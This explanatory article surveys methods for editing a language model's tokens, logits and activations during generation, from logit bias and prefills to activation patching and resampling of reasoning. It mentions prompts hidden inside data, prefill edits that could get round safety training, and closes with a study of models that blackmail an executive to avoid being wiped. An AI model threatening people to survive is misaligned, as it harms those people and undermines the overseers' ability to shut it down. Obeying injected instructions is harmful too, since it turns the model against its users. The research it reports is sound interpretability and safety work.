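# Editing tokens and activations during generation to inspect and control language models

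## Where a language model can be read and edited during generation

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The network uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. A sampling program then draws one token and adds it to the text, which becomes the next input. At each step, the text, the probabilities and the numbers inside the network are in computer memory, where anyone with enough access can read them, or change them and let the computation continue. Researchers do this to find out how a model reaches an answer and to push it towards a different one, and developers do it when they audit a model before release.

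### From a prompt to the next token

A tokenizer splits the prompt "The capital of France is" into tokens, probably five, one per word. The model looks up a vector for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer and one token position. The running activation at each position is called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of models including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the stream at "France" encodes little more than the word itself. By the last layer, the stream at "is" holds what the model needs to predict the next token.

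A layer does two jobs. Attention brings information from earlier positions to the current one, so that "is" can pick up something from "France" and "capital". A feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Both add their output to the stream and leave in place what was already there. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *LM-Debugger*, write the feed-forward step like this:

x̃ = x + FFN(x), where FFN(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … and mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

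Here x is the stream at one position and f is a simple non-linear function. The vectors kᵢ and vᵢ are parameters, which stay fixed after training. The coefficients mᵢ are activations, which the layer computes for each input by comparing the stream with each kᵢ. A feed-forward layer therefore mixes a large number of fixed vectors vᵢ in proportions that depend on the text, and many of those vectors promote a recognisable group of words.

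Because the layers add to the stream gradually, its intermediate states can often be interpreted. Geva and colleagues applied the final output step of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to the stream at each layer while the model processed "This book is for". Up to layer 11 of 24, the top candidates for the next word mostly related to the book's purpose, such as "sale" and "example". From layer 12, words for the audience, such as "anyone" and "ages", ranked higher, and the last layers added more specific ones, such as "beginners" and "adults".

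After the last layer the model multiplies the stream at the final position by a fixed unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, and raising it flattens the distribution. As an invented example, suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and "Paris" scores 9, "located" 7 and "a" 6. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. At T = 2 they are about 63, 23 and 14 per cent. The sampling program draws a token with these probabilities, say "Paris", and appends it to the input. The input is now six tokens long, and the model runs again. It usually keeps its results for the first five positions in a key-value cache, so it only has to compute the new position.

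### What each edit changes downstream

When someone replaces a token in the text, the model has to recompute its activations at that position and every later one. If "France" becomes "Italy" in "The capital of France", the results for "The capital of" remain valid, because attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens. Anything the model had already written after the replaced word stays in the text, with new activations, until someone has the model generate that passage again. Adding tokens at the end takes less computation because all the earlier results remain valid. One example is a prefill, which is text that someone else places in the model's own turn. The model processes the added tokens and continues from them, and the input carries no label showing that someone else chose them.

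Logit edits have a much shorter reach. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for one of its programming interfaces (APIs), describes a setting called logit_bias that adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of a chosen token before sampling. In the toy example, a bias of −100 on "Paris" leaves "located" with 73 per cent and "a" with 27. The bias doesn't change the activations at that position, because the network has already computed them. If sampling produces the same token as it would have without the bias, the edit has no effect on anything that follows. Otherwise, it affects what follows only through the new token, as though someone had typed it.

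An activation edit changes values inside the network before it computes the logits. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with Meta's Llama-3-8B. Setting three neurons in layer 16 to 5 while the model processed the prompt "The truth is the" changed the most likely next token from "truth" to "lie". Unlike a replaced word, an altered activation doesn't appear in the transcript, so a reader can see only its effect on the text that follows.

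How far an edit spreads depends on where it is made. Changing the residual stream at one layer and position alters the later layers at that position and, through attention, the later layers at every later position. Earlier positions and earlier layers don't change. An edit after the last layer directly affects only the logits at its own position, because no attention steps remain. An edit at a middle layer can spread through many later layers, but those layers can also transform it or cancel it. A single edit can have a lasting effect because the model caches the altered results and later tokens attend to them. Many methods still repeat the edit at each new token to keep its effect steady through a long answer.

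### Reading and writing

Reading means extracting information from a model's internals without altering its computation, while writing means changing a token, logit or activation so that the computation continues from the changed state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does both with one set of vectors, which gives each word in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream. To read an activation, the researchers calculate which words it favours, separately from the model's own run. To write, they measure how much of each of two chosen directions the activation contains, swap the two amounts, put the edited activation back and run the remaining layers.

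It is tempting to equate reading with understanding a model and writing with controlling it, but each operation can serve either purpose.

| | To understand the model | To control the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading** | Geva and colleagues follow GPT-2's candidates for "This book is for" from layer to layer | A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, scores each new token, and a high score stops the answer or triggers an edit |
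| **Writing** | Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues copy an activation from a prompt about the Colosseum into one about the Louvre, and the predicted city changes from Paris to Rome | Geva and colleagues switch on vectors that promote favourable adjectives, and GPT-2 continues restaurant reviews in a warmer tone |

The Colosseum experiment is an example of activation patching. The researchers run the model on "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and save the layer-5 activation at the last token of "Colosseum". They then run the same sentence about the Louvre, replacing the layer-5 activation at the last token of "Louvre" with the saved one. The model now answers "Rome", which shows that later layers use this activation to name the city. Reading the activation alone could not have shown this, because an activation can contain information that no later layer uses.

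A probe that monitors a model's output can control it only through an attached rule, such as stopping generation, handing over to a person, or writing something into the activations. Such a system can fail because the probe misclassifies the text or because the response to a correct alarm does not work.

Geva and colleagues' restaurant-review experiment belongs in the cell for edits made to control a model, and its evidence is limited. The researchers picked five or six vectors for each sentiment and published ten-token continuations of four openings from Yelp reviews. They judged every continuation a success, but for the opening "We went on a weeknight. Place was", the negative edit produced "too far for us to get lost", which barely reads as a complaint. Four examples are enough to show that an edit has an effect but too few to establish a success rate.

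### How editing differs from retraining

None of these edits change the model's parameters, so the model behaves as it did before once the edit stops and the altered text or cached state is gone. In the formula above, LM-Debugger sets the coefficients mᵢ and leaves the vectors vᵢ unchanged, so, as Geva and colleagues note, it changes only how strongly the model's stored information shows in its predictions. Retraining changes the vectors and the model's other parameters, and those changes persist for every later prompt.

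One recent training method uses both. In *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt mathematics problems and separated the attempts that reached a verified correct answer within a token budget from the rest. The difference between the two groups' average activations gave them a steering vector, a direction they could add to the activations of a frozen copy of the model. They tested it on unfinished attempts from the less successful group. With DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, adding the vector raised the share of continuations that ended in a correct answer from 26.6 to 66.0 per cent.

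That gain lasts only while the vector is applied. To make an improvement permanent, Lu and colleagues trained a second copy of the model, the student, to match the steered copy's next-token probabilities on the student's own answers. Without the vector, the student averaged 71.9 per cent on four sets of competition problems, against 67.6 for the original model. This shows that a model's weights can be trained to match the output of a copy whose activations were edited. These scores come from different tasks than the earlier pair, so they do not show how much of the steering effect survived the transfer.

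### What commercial interfaces allow

Text edits need an interface that accepts them. In Anthropic's 2025 documentation of prefills, an example reply began "Hello, my name is" and the model continued it with "Claude" and an offer of help. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, prefills now return an error on both models, and developers should put instructions in the system prompt instead. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 can also reject prefills, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

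The Chinese company DeepSeek still lets developers write the start of a model's reply, as a beta feature. In DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)*, the developer marks the last message as the assistant's own and sets a "prefix" option. The sample request starts the answer with the opening of a Python code block, so that the model has to continue in code. Under DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* reference, developers can also write the start of the model's reasoning, the step-by-step working before the answer.

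Anthropic, by contrast, restricts edits to conversations that contain a model's reasoning. Its API returns the reasoning in encrypted blocks, which developers send back on each turn so that the model can use its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether the system prompt, the tools and the preceding messages still match the ones that produced each block, and returns an error if they don't. The check covers all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. For four other recent models, it covers only accounts opened on or after August 31, 2026. Anthropic added the check to prevent distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. By editing the conversation before a block, a user could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. The company acknowledges that such edits also have legitimate uses. Developers can still change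 earlier turns if they let the API drop the affected blocks, but the model then answers without that reasoning. Outside researchers can therefore no longer hold a Claude model's hidden reasoning fixed while varying the conversation around it, at least on the models and accounts that the check covers.

Access to logits is similarly limited. Besides logit_bias, OpenAI's API lets developers set the temperature and request the log probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, but according to the same reference page, support varies, particularly for newer reasoning models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and log-probability settings from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" level, so developers can't see log probabilities or change the temperature on those models. GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna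 do have that level. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, also listed logit_bias as unsupported on reasoning models in documentation from the GPT-5 period.

Anthropic also tells developers to leave out the sampling settings on its newest models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why log probabilities had worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash and then disappeared. The reply was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them.

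### Tools for editing activations

Commercial APIs do not expose activations, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out. A company can edit the activations of its own models, but everyone else needs a model with downloadable weights and either a machine that can hold it or a service that runs the edits for them. Size is an obstacle because just loading a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory.

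LM-Debugger, a browser-based tool built around GPT-2 in 2022, was an early attempt to make such editing easy. For each layer, it lists the ten feed-forward vectors that contribute most to the current prediction. Users can switch each vector off, which sets its coefficient to zero, or on, which gives it the same coefficient as the strongest vector in that layer. The setting holds for the whole generation. A search index shows which words each vector promotes. Geva and colleagues searched for "software", "developer" and "engineer" and found two suitable vectors, 0.002 per cent of those in the network. Switching both on changed GPT-2's top continuations of "My wife is working as a" from nurse, teacher and waitress to software, programmer, consultant and developer.

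NNsight is a more general Python library that works with any PyTorch model. Researchers write ordinary code that names a layer and assigns new values to its activations. NNsight collects these instructions into an "intervention graph" and carries them out as the model runs. With one extra setting, it sends the graph to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large open models loaded on shared processors. NDIF runs the edited model and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. Because the code is otherwise the same, a researcher can debug an experiment locally on a small model and then run it on a large model that NDIF hosts.

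Neither tool shows the user which activation to edit. The *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) addresses this with auxiliary networks called transcoders. A transcoder re-expresses a feed-forward layer's computation as a small number of active features. Each feature is a direction or unit that researchers take to stand for one concept. The library traces which features contributed to a prediction and draws them as a graph. The user can then edit any feature by specifying its layer, token position, index and new value.

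Hanna and colleagues tried this on Google's Gemma-2 (2B), with a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph contained features for Texas, and a similar prompt about Oakland had turned up features for California. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and raised the California features to ten times their original value. Before the edit, "Austin" was the most likely answer, at 44 per cent. Afterwards, "Sacramento" was the most likely, at 30 per cent, and "Austin" had fallen to 9 per cent. The model seems to work out the state before the capital, although it took changes of this size to redirect it.

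In another experiment, the edit stayed active while Gemma wrote several tokens. Given the start of a Spanish sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, Gemma normally continued in Spanish, writing that he plays basketball in the NBA. When the Spanish features were set to −2 times their usual value, it switched to English as intended, but also wrote that Jordan played for the Boston Celtics, a team he never joined.

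The library handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, and only those for which someone has trained transcoders. It also holds the attention pattern fixed while it traces, so it often misses the features that determine where attention goes. People who do not program can do the same tracing and editing on the website Neuronpedia, with Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen-3 (4 billion).

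## Changing the text and the token probabilities to control an answer

Developers who cannot or do not want to work with a model's activations can instead edit its text and token probabilities. The smallest such edit adds a bias b to one token's logit.

### Biasing individual tokens

The effect is easiest to see in a token's odds, which are its probability p divided by the probability of all the other tokens together. At temperature 1, adding b to the logit multiplies the odds by e^b:

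p′ / (1 − p′) = e^b · p / (1 − p)

Suppose a token has probability 0.30 and the bias b is −2. The token's odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by e^−2, about 0.135, gives odds of 0.058 and a new probability of about 0.055. The other tokens gain the lost probability in proportion to what they had, so each becomes 1.35 times as likely. A bias of +2 would raise the same token from 0.30 to 0.76, but would raise a token at 0.001 only to about 0.007.

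A moderate negative bias will not reliably keep a token out of a long text. If a token had an independent 0.30 chance of appearing at each of ten positions, it would appear at least once in 97 per cent of texts. With a bias of −2 at every position, it would still appear in 43 per cent. Banning a token requires a much larger negative bias.

In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a model's answers with biases alone. They added the same vector, with one entry for each of about 128,000 tokens, to the logits of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at every step. To set the entries, they had the model answer practice problems and checked its answers. A token got a higher bias if it appeared often in correct answers. They weighted each appearance by the inverse of the probability the model had given the token, so that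 tokens gained no advantage from being common. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 30.3 to 33.1 per cent. On the science questions of GPQA it rose from 22 to 29 per cent, but with 45 questions the margin of error is about 13 points either way.

The gains are small because the learned vector is fixed, while the ideal correction to a token's logit changes with the text. Cohen and colleagues show that this correction is log Z(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁, y), where Z measures how well the answer is likely to turn out if the model writes token y after the prompt x and the text so far, then continues unaided. A fixed vector can match it only if the best adjustment for each token is the same everywhere, apart from a constant that softmax ignores. This is roughly true of formatting and of phrases that end an answer, but not of the choice of a theorem or the next number in a calculation. The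 learned biases mostly promoted tokens used for formatting or for ending an answer. When the researchers rewarded short answers instead, the average length of Llama's answers fell from 941 to 864 tokens. Fine-tuning for short, correct answers reduced it to 466.

### Suppressing "wait"

A cruder edit can shorten reasoning more. Reasoning models often keep checking a result they have already reached, and the checks tend to open with "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alternatively". In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) ran Alibaba's QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and listed the words that most often marked these checks. The list also includes "but", "maybe" and "check". For each model they tested, they collected every token containing one of the words, removed accidental matches such as "Ohio"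 for "oh", and set the logits of the remaining tokens to a large negative value throughout the answer.

On three sets of competition problems, this shortened the output of three models by 13 to 31 per cent and left accuracy roughly unchanged. QwQ-32B's average output on AIME 2025 fell from 15,240 to 10,548 tokens, while its accuracy went from 66.7 to 68.0 per cent. Accuracy fell more on some visual tasks. Kimi-VL, a model that reasons about images, dropped from 34.8 to 27.5 per cent on the EMMA-mini benchmark as its output shrank by 60 per cent.

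Banning the words doesn't stop a model from checking its work. In one example from Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B still noticed that one root of an equation was invalid and discarded it. Trying to remove the reasoning altogether did far more harm. A prompt designed to skip it cut QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2025 to 40 per cent, although part of that drop may come from the tighter token limit in this condition. Even with this prompt, the model wrote about 8,000 tokens. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) describes this as common among models trained by reinforcement learning, which often keep reasoning when told to answer directly, whereas models trained on written examples of reasoning usually comply.

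Suppression may save so much text because one "wait" leads to others. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), inserting a single "wait" made further ones about a hundred times more probable. A logit penalty on such words saved around 1,000 tokens per response with little loss of accuracy. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) proposes blocking "wait" only when its probability is below a threshold, because a "wait" that opens a needless confirmation of earlier work tends to have a lower probability than one that opens a useful check. The measured probabilities suggest a threshold of about 0.3.

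### Steering style through the logits

Word choice also affects style. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park et al., 2026) introduces SWAI, a method that uses news articles rewritten at elementary, intermediate and advanced reading levels to score how strongly each token is associated with one level. During generation, SWAI takes the 100 most likely next tokens, picks the 50 with the highest scores for the target level and adds 1.5 to their logits. This makes each of the 50 about 4.5 times as likely relative to the tokens without the bias. SWAI leaves the logits of tokens outside the top 100 unchanged, which is meant to keep the text fluent.

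With Llama 3.1 8B, a GPT-4o judge recognised the intended level in 84.5 per cent of texts, compared with 37.1 per cent when only a prompt asked for that level. A bias of 1.0 gave 64.7 per cent. Biases of 2.0 and 2.5 also did worse than 1.5, because the model began to choose words that fitted the level but not the sentence. The choice of tokens matters too. When An and colleagues used another level's scores, accuracy on elementary texts fell from 91.7 to 9.5 per cent.

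The comparison with prompting overstates SWAI's advantage, however, because the researchers used versions of Llama without instruction training, which follow prompts poorly. Human annotators recognised the levels between 63 and 78 per cent of the time on average, less often than GPT-4o did.

An and colleagues argue that logit steering has two advantages over adding vectors to activations: it needs no access to the network's layers, and it is less likely to harm fluency. The first advantage is clear, but they did not test the second. They compared SWAI only with prompting and two older logit methods, GeDi and DExperts, so their results do not show whether logit steering works better or worse than activation steering.

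### Prefills and inserted reasoning

A prefill goes further than a bias because it fixes tokens regardless of their probabilities. If x is the prompt and v is the prefilled text, the model samples its continuation y from p(y | x, v) instead of p(y | x).

Forcing a token differs from waiting for the model to write it. Cohen and colleagues mark the forced case with do(yₜ = y), a notation from the study of causation. As an invented example, suppose a model opens 5 per cent of its answers with "Unfortunately", mostly when the answer is disappointing. A prefill can put that word after any question. Prefilled text can therefore be off-policy, meaning text the model would not plausibly have written in that context.

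*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) extends the idea to any point in the reasoning. Let r be the reasoning so far and LM(x, r) the next token the model would write. Before each token, a function called intervene looks at x and r and returns either "no intervention" or a new text r̃:

- If it returns "no intervention", the reasoning becomes r followed by LM(x, r).
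- Otherwise, the reasoning becomes r̃.

Because r̃ replaces everything written so far, the function can insert, delete or rewrite text. Most of the experiments use a simple version that appends a fixed sentence when r ends with a trigger string. The trigger can be a word such as "wait" or the marker that closes the reasoning, but the marker that opens the reasoning worked best. With that trigger, Thinking Intervention amounts to prefilling the start of the reasoning.

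In one example, a user wants to write an itinerary without commas. The inserted sentence is "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas", and the model continues reasoning from there. On IFEval, a benchmark of about 500 prompts with checkable instructions like this one, inserting such sentences raised the accuracy of four open models by 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points. Much of that gain comes from restating the instruction, since the reported advantage over a prompt that already contained the reminder was only 1.9 points.

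Placement mattered more when instructions conflicted. The SEP benchmark hides an irrelevant instruction inside the data a model processes. R1-Qwen-32B, one of the smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, ignored the hidden instruction in 46.2 per cent of cases when the prompt included a reminder. Adding a sentence to the start of the model's reasoning that said which instructions to follow raised this to 66.4 per cent, with almost no change in performance on the main task.

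The same model and smaller models in its family refused fewer than 20 per cent of the harmful requests in XSTest, a safety benchmark. Starting their reasoning with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" increased refusals by about 40 percentage points. XSTest also contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and the two larger models answered these nearly as often as before. With both the insertion and a prompt that put safety first, R1-Qwen-32B refused about 75 per cent of harmful requests and complied with 95 per cent of harmless ones. A longer safety text increased refusals of harmful requests further, but also made the model refuse more harmless questions.

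Insertions in the middle or near the end of the reasoning had less effect on safety. The researchers suspect that a line of reasoning becomes harder to redirect as it grows. Their attention maps also show that later reasoning attends more to earlier reasoning than to the prompt, which could explain why a sentence works better in the reasoning than in the prompt. However, they did not test this explanation by altering the attention. They also warn that an interface for editing reasoning could help attackers get around a model's safety training.

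### Handing single tokens to a stronger model

Thinking Intervention needs someone to decide what to insert and when. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, leave both choices to a second model. A small base model, one without reasoning training, writes the answer. At each position, a larger reasoning model reads the same text and computes its own next-token probabilities. The disagreement score is the cross-entropy between the two distributions:

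sₜ = − Σ p_base(y) · log p_reasoning(y)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The score is high when the base model assigns high probability to tokens that the reasoning model assigns low probability. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, and the base model assigns them probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent. If the reasoning model assigns the same probabilities, the score is about 0.33. If it assigns 5 and 95 per cent, the score is about 2.70.

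Before using the method, Shen and colleagues collect scores from the base model's answers to a set of calibration problems. They choose a fraction r of the highest scores to count as spikes, which fixes a threshold τ. They also calculate λ, the average score among the spikes divided by the average of all scores. During generation, the reasoning model takes over when the gate gₜ equals 1:

gₜ = 1 if sₜ > τ and sₜ > λ · s̄ₜ, otherwise 0

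Here s̄ₜ is the average score over the preceding W tokens, so a spike must stand out from those scores as well as from the calibration data. The reasoning model then writes one token. The base model continues from it, and the comparison resumes at the next position.

Shen and colleagues tested this on six mathematics benchmarks, with Qwen3-0.6B-Base as the writer and the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B as the helper. The table gives averages as percentages.

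| Source of the tokens | Accuracy | Solved at least once in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone (0.6B) | 13.0 | 36.0 |
| 25% replaced at random positions | 26.4 | 55.2 |
| 25% replaced, all at the start | 25.7 | 58.4 |
| About 4% replaced by the gate | 29.1 | 61.4 |
| About 13% replaced by the gate | 52.4 | 80.0 |
| Reasoning model of the same size (0.6B) | 43.4 | 64.1 |
| Helper alone (8B) | 78.1 | 87.3 |

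Replacing 4 per cent of tokens at the spikes did more than replacing 25 per cent elsewhere, which is good evidence that the positions matter. Using the right-hand column, Shen and colleagues report that the gate "recovers" 91 per cent of the gap to the 0.6B reasoning model at the smaller budget and 157 per cent at the larger one. In plain accuracy, the gate closes 53 and 130 per cent of that gap. If the target is instead the 8B helper, which supplies the tokens, the gate closes 25 and 61 per cent of the gap.

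The replaced tokens often set the direction of the reasoning. Planning words made up 1.9 per cent of the base model's classified tokens but 33 per cent of the replacements. In one example, the base model misread a word problem about football goals and got stuck in a loop. When the helper's "Hmm", "But" and "Wait" replaced a few of its tokens, it reread the problem and reached the right answer. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that reasoning models do nearly as well without such words, since a trained reasoning model produces more of them than it needs and a base model produces too few.

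Spikes also tended to fall where the base model was uncertain. Cross-entropy includes the base model's uncertainty and rises with it even when the two models agree, which explains part of this overlap. The method saves no computation, since both models run at every token. Shen and colleagues present it mainly as a diagnosis of where base models go wrong. They mention a gate that needs less computation because it uses only the base model's uncertainty, and it keeps most of the benefit.

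### Whether models recover from altered steps

Inserted text controls an answer only if the model builds on it. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested how often reasoning models recover from changes to their reasoning. They took mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine open-weight models had solved, and split each model's reasoning into steps. They altered the reasoning 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the way through, deleted everything after the change and had the same model continue eight times. A model counted as recovered if at least five of the eight continuations ended in the correct answer.

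The seven alterations ranged from harmless to hostile. For QwQ-32B, they changed the length of the reasoning as follows.

| Alteration | What the researchers did | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Step from another model | Added a correct step in another style | +8% |
| Paraphrase | Reworded all the reasoning so far | −44% |
| Random characters | Inserted noise until it filled a third of the step | +6% |
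| Wikipedia text | Replaced the step with an unrelated paragraph | +167% |
| Wrong step | Added faulty arithmetic or logic | +16% |
| False fact | Inserted an invented mathematical statement | +18% |
| Unrelated reasoning | Replaced the step with the start of another task | +35% |

Most models recovered from most alterations. With the alteration at 30 per cent, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B recovered in 65.3 per cent of cases, R1-Distill-Llama-8B in 94.0 per cent and QwQ-32B in 99.3 per cent. Recovery depended much more on which model continued the reasoning than on which model began it. QwQ-32B recovered in 97.1 per cent of cases when it continued altered reasoning from the 1.5B model, while the 1.5B model recovered in 67.1 per cent when it continued altered reasoning from QwQ-32B. The smallest model could solve every problem in the set, so these rates would probably be lower on difficult problems.

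Recovery usually began with an expression of doubt. After a Wikipedia passage about slavery, for example, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote "Wait, hold on", then wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and resumed work on that problem. Such sentences made up about 15 per cent of unaltered reasoning. They became more common after an alteration, then returned to their usual frequency within about five sentences. Adding "Wait" by hand sometimes helped too. On the logic problems, it raised recovery from unrelated reasoning by 20.5 percentage points when the alteration came early, but recovery from a wrong step by less than one point.

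Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It kept the content but removed most of the hesitation, and the models then continued in the same confident style. Doubt stayed at about half its usual level, and accuracy fell more consistently than under any other alteration, including the outright errors. Wang and colleagues found that suppressing similar words did little harm on difficult mathematics, but they had not otherwise altered the reasoning.

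Because models can recover from errors, a false step is likely to have little effect on the answer when the model can check it against the problem. This helps to explain why handwritten edits to reasoning often have little effect. The sentences in the Thinking Intervention experiments stated an aim compatible with the request, so the model had no such check to make. The paraphrases lasted because they changed the manner of the reasoning without introducing errors for the model to correct. Both studies also found that early edits had more influence than late ones. Repeating a false step does not necessarily make it more effective. QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B still answered more than 99 per cent of the problems correctly after up to five wrong steps with room to reason between them.

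## Resampling reasoning to find out which steps matter

The sampling program draws each token at random, so a transcript records only one of the many paths a model could have taken from the same prompt. It does not show whether the answer would have been different without a particular sentence. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) give an example from a geometry problem in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. The model first wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and much later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, but the second uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52 to about 94 per cent.

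Language models did poorly at picking out such sentences from the text alone. The best of the four that Du and colleagues tested scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training models for the task raised scores on wrong solutions, but on correct ones the trained models still reached only 10 to 20 per cent of the maximum.

### Measuring the effect of one sentence

Early tests relied on handwritten edits. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered a model's reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses two similar edits, modelled on theirs: replacing the reasoning with "..." and inserting a mistake that implies the opposite answer. Such edits can show that a model depends on its reasoning, but they can mislead researchers about which part matters. Many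 solutions end with a line such as "The answer is X", and according to *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), models of 3 to 32 billion parameters tend to follow that line instead of working out the answer again from the steps. Changing the line can therefore have a large effect even if the model worked out the answer in earlier steps.

Another approach is to interrupt the model after each sentence and make it answer immediately. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Thought Anchors*, and calculations seemed to matter most. However, if a model always does the decisive calculation late, its forced answers will be poor until then, so the earlier sentence that led to the calculation will look unimportant.

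Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish its reasoning. To assess a sentence Sᵢ, they keep the text before it and generate 100 continuations that start with Sᵢ and 100 in which the model writes a new sentence Tᵢ at that point. They then compare the final answers. Because Tᵢ often repeats what Sᵢ said, they count only continuations in which the two differ in meaning. An embedding model turns sentences into vectors, and two sentences count as different if their vectors are less similar than those of the median pair in the dataset. The resulting score is called counterfactual importance:

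importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Here A is the answer with Sᵢ in place, A′ is the answer after resampling, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". D_KL is the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they move apart:

D_KL[ p ‖ q ] = Σₐ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) )

As an invented example, suppose a model is deciding whether a shop should refund a customer, and its reasoning includes "The receipt is more than 30 days old." With this sentence in place, 20 of 100 continuations end in "yes". When the model resamples the sentence, 50 of 100 do. But 40 of the new continuations begin with another remark about the age of the receipt, and only 8 of those end in "yes". Of the other 60, 42 do, or 70 per cent. Using natural logarithms, the sentence's counterfactual importance is

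0.7 · log(0.7 / 0.2) + 0.3 · log(0.3 / 0.8) ≈ 0.58

Without the filter for meaning, the comparison would be between 50 and 20 per cent, and the score would be only 0.22.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, using one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25 to 75 per cent of the time. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt scored higher than calculations or recalled facts. This fits Shen and colleagues' finding that planning words were important. As a check, Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. The results correlated positively with those from resampling for 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20.

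Resampling takes a lot of compute. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations from every sentence would mean generating about 14,400 per solution. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also criticizes resampling for the compute it needs, and for doing a poor job of isolating one step's effect on another, since it regenerates everything that follows. The paper instead proposes fitting a causal model to the effects of masking or removing parts of the reasoning.

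### Content that comes back

Removing a sentence doesn't stop the model from making the same point later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, introduce two measures that take this into account. The first, resilience, counts how many interventions a sentence's content survives:

1. Resample from the sentence's position and find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the original.
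2. If the match is close enough, add one to the count, move to the matching sentence and resample from there.
3. Stop when the new text contains no close match.

The second measure, counterfactual++ importance, uses only continuations from which the content has disappeared completely:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

In the refund example, suppose that 30 of the 60 continuations with a different opening later mention the receipt's age, and 15 of those end in "yes". The other 30 never mention it, and 27 of those end in "yes". Counting only the second group, the comparison is between 90 and 20 per cent, and the score rises from 0.58 to 1.15.

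### Self-preservation and blackmail

Macar and colleagues used these measures to test a common explanation of why models blackmail someone in a well-known experiment. In the scenario, from Lynch and colleagues' *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a model plays Alex, an email assistant at a consulting firm. Alex learns from emails that the firm will wipe it at 5 pm, that the chief technology officer, Kyle, can stop this, and that Kyle is having an affair. Models sometimes threaten to expose him. Their reasoning often contains sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which suggests that they blackmail him to survive.

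The researchers collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B. They generated 100 continuations for every sentence in these traces. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

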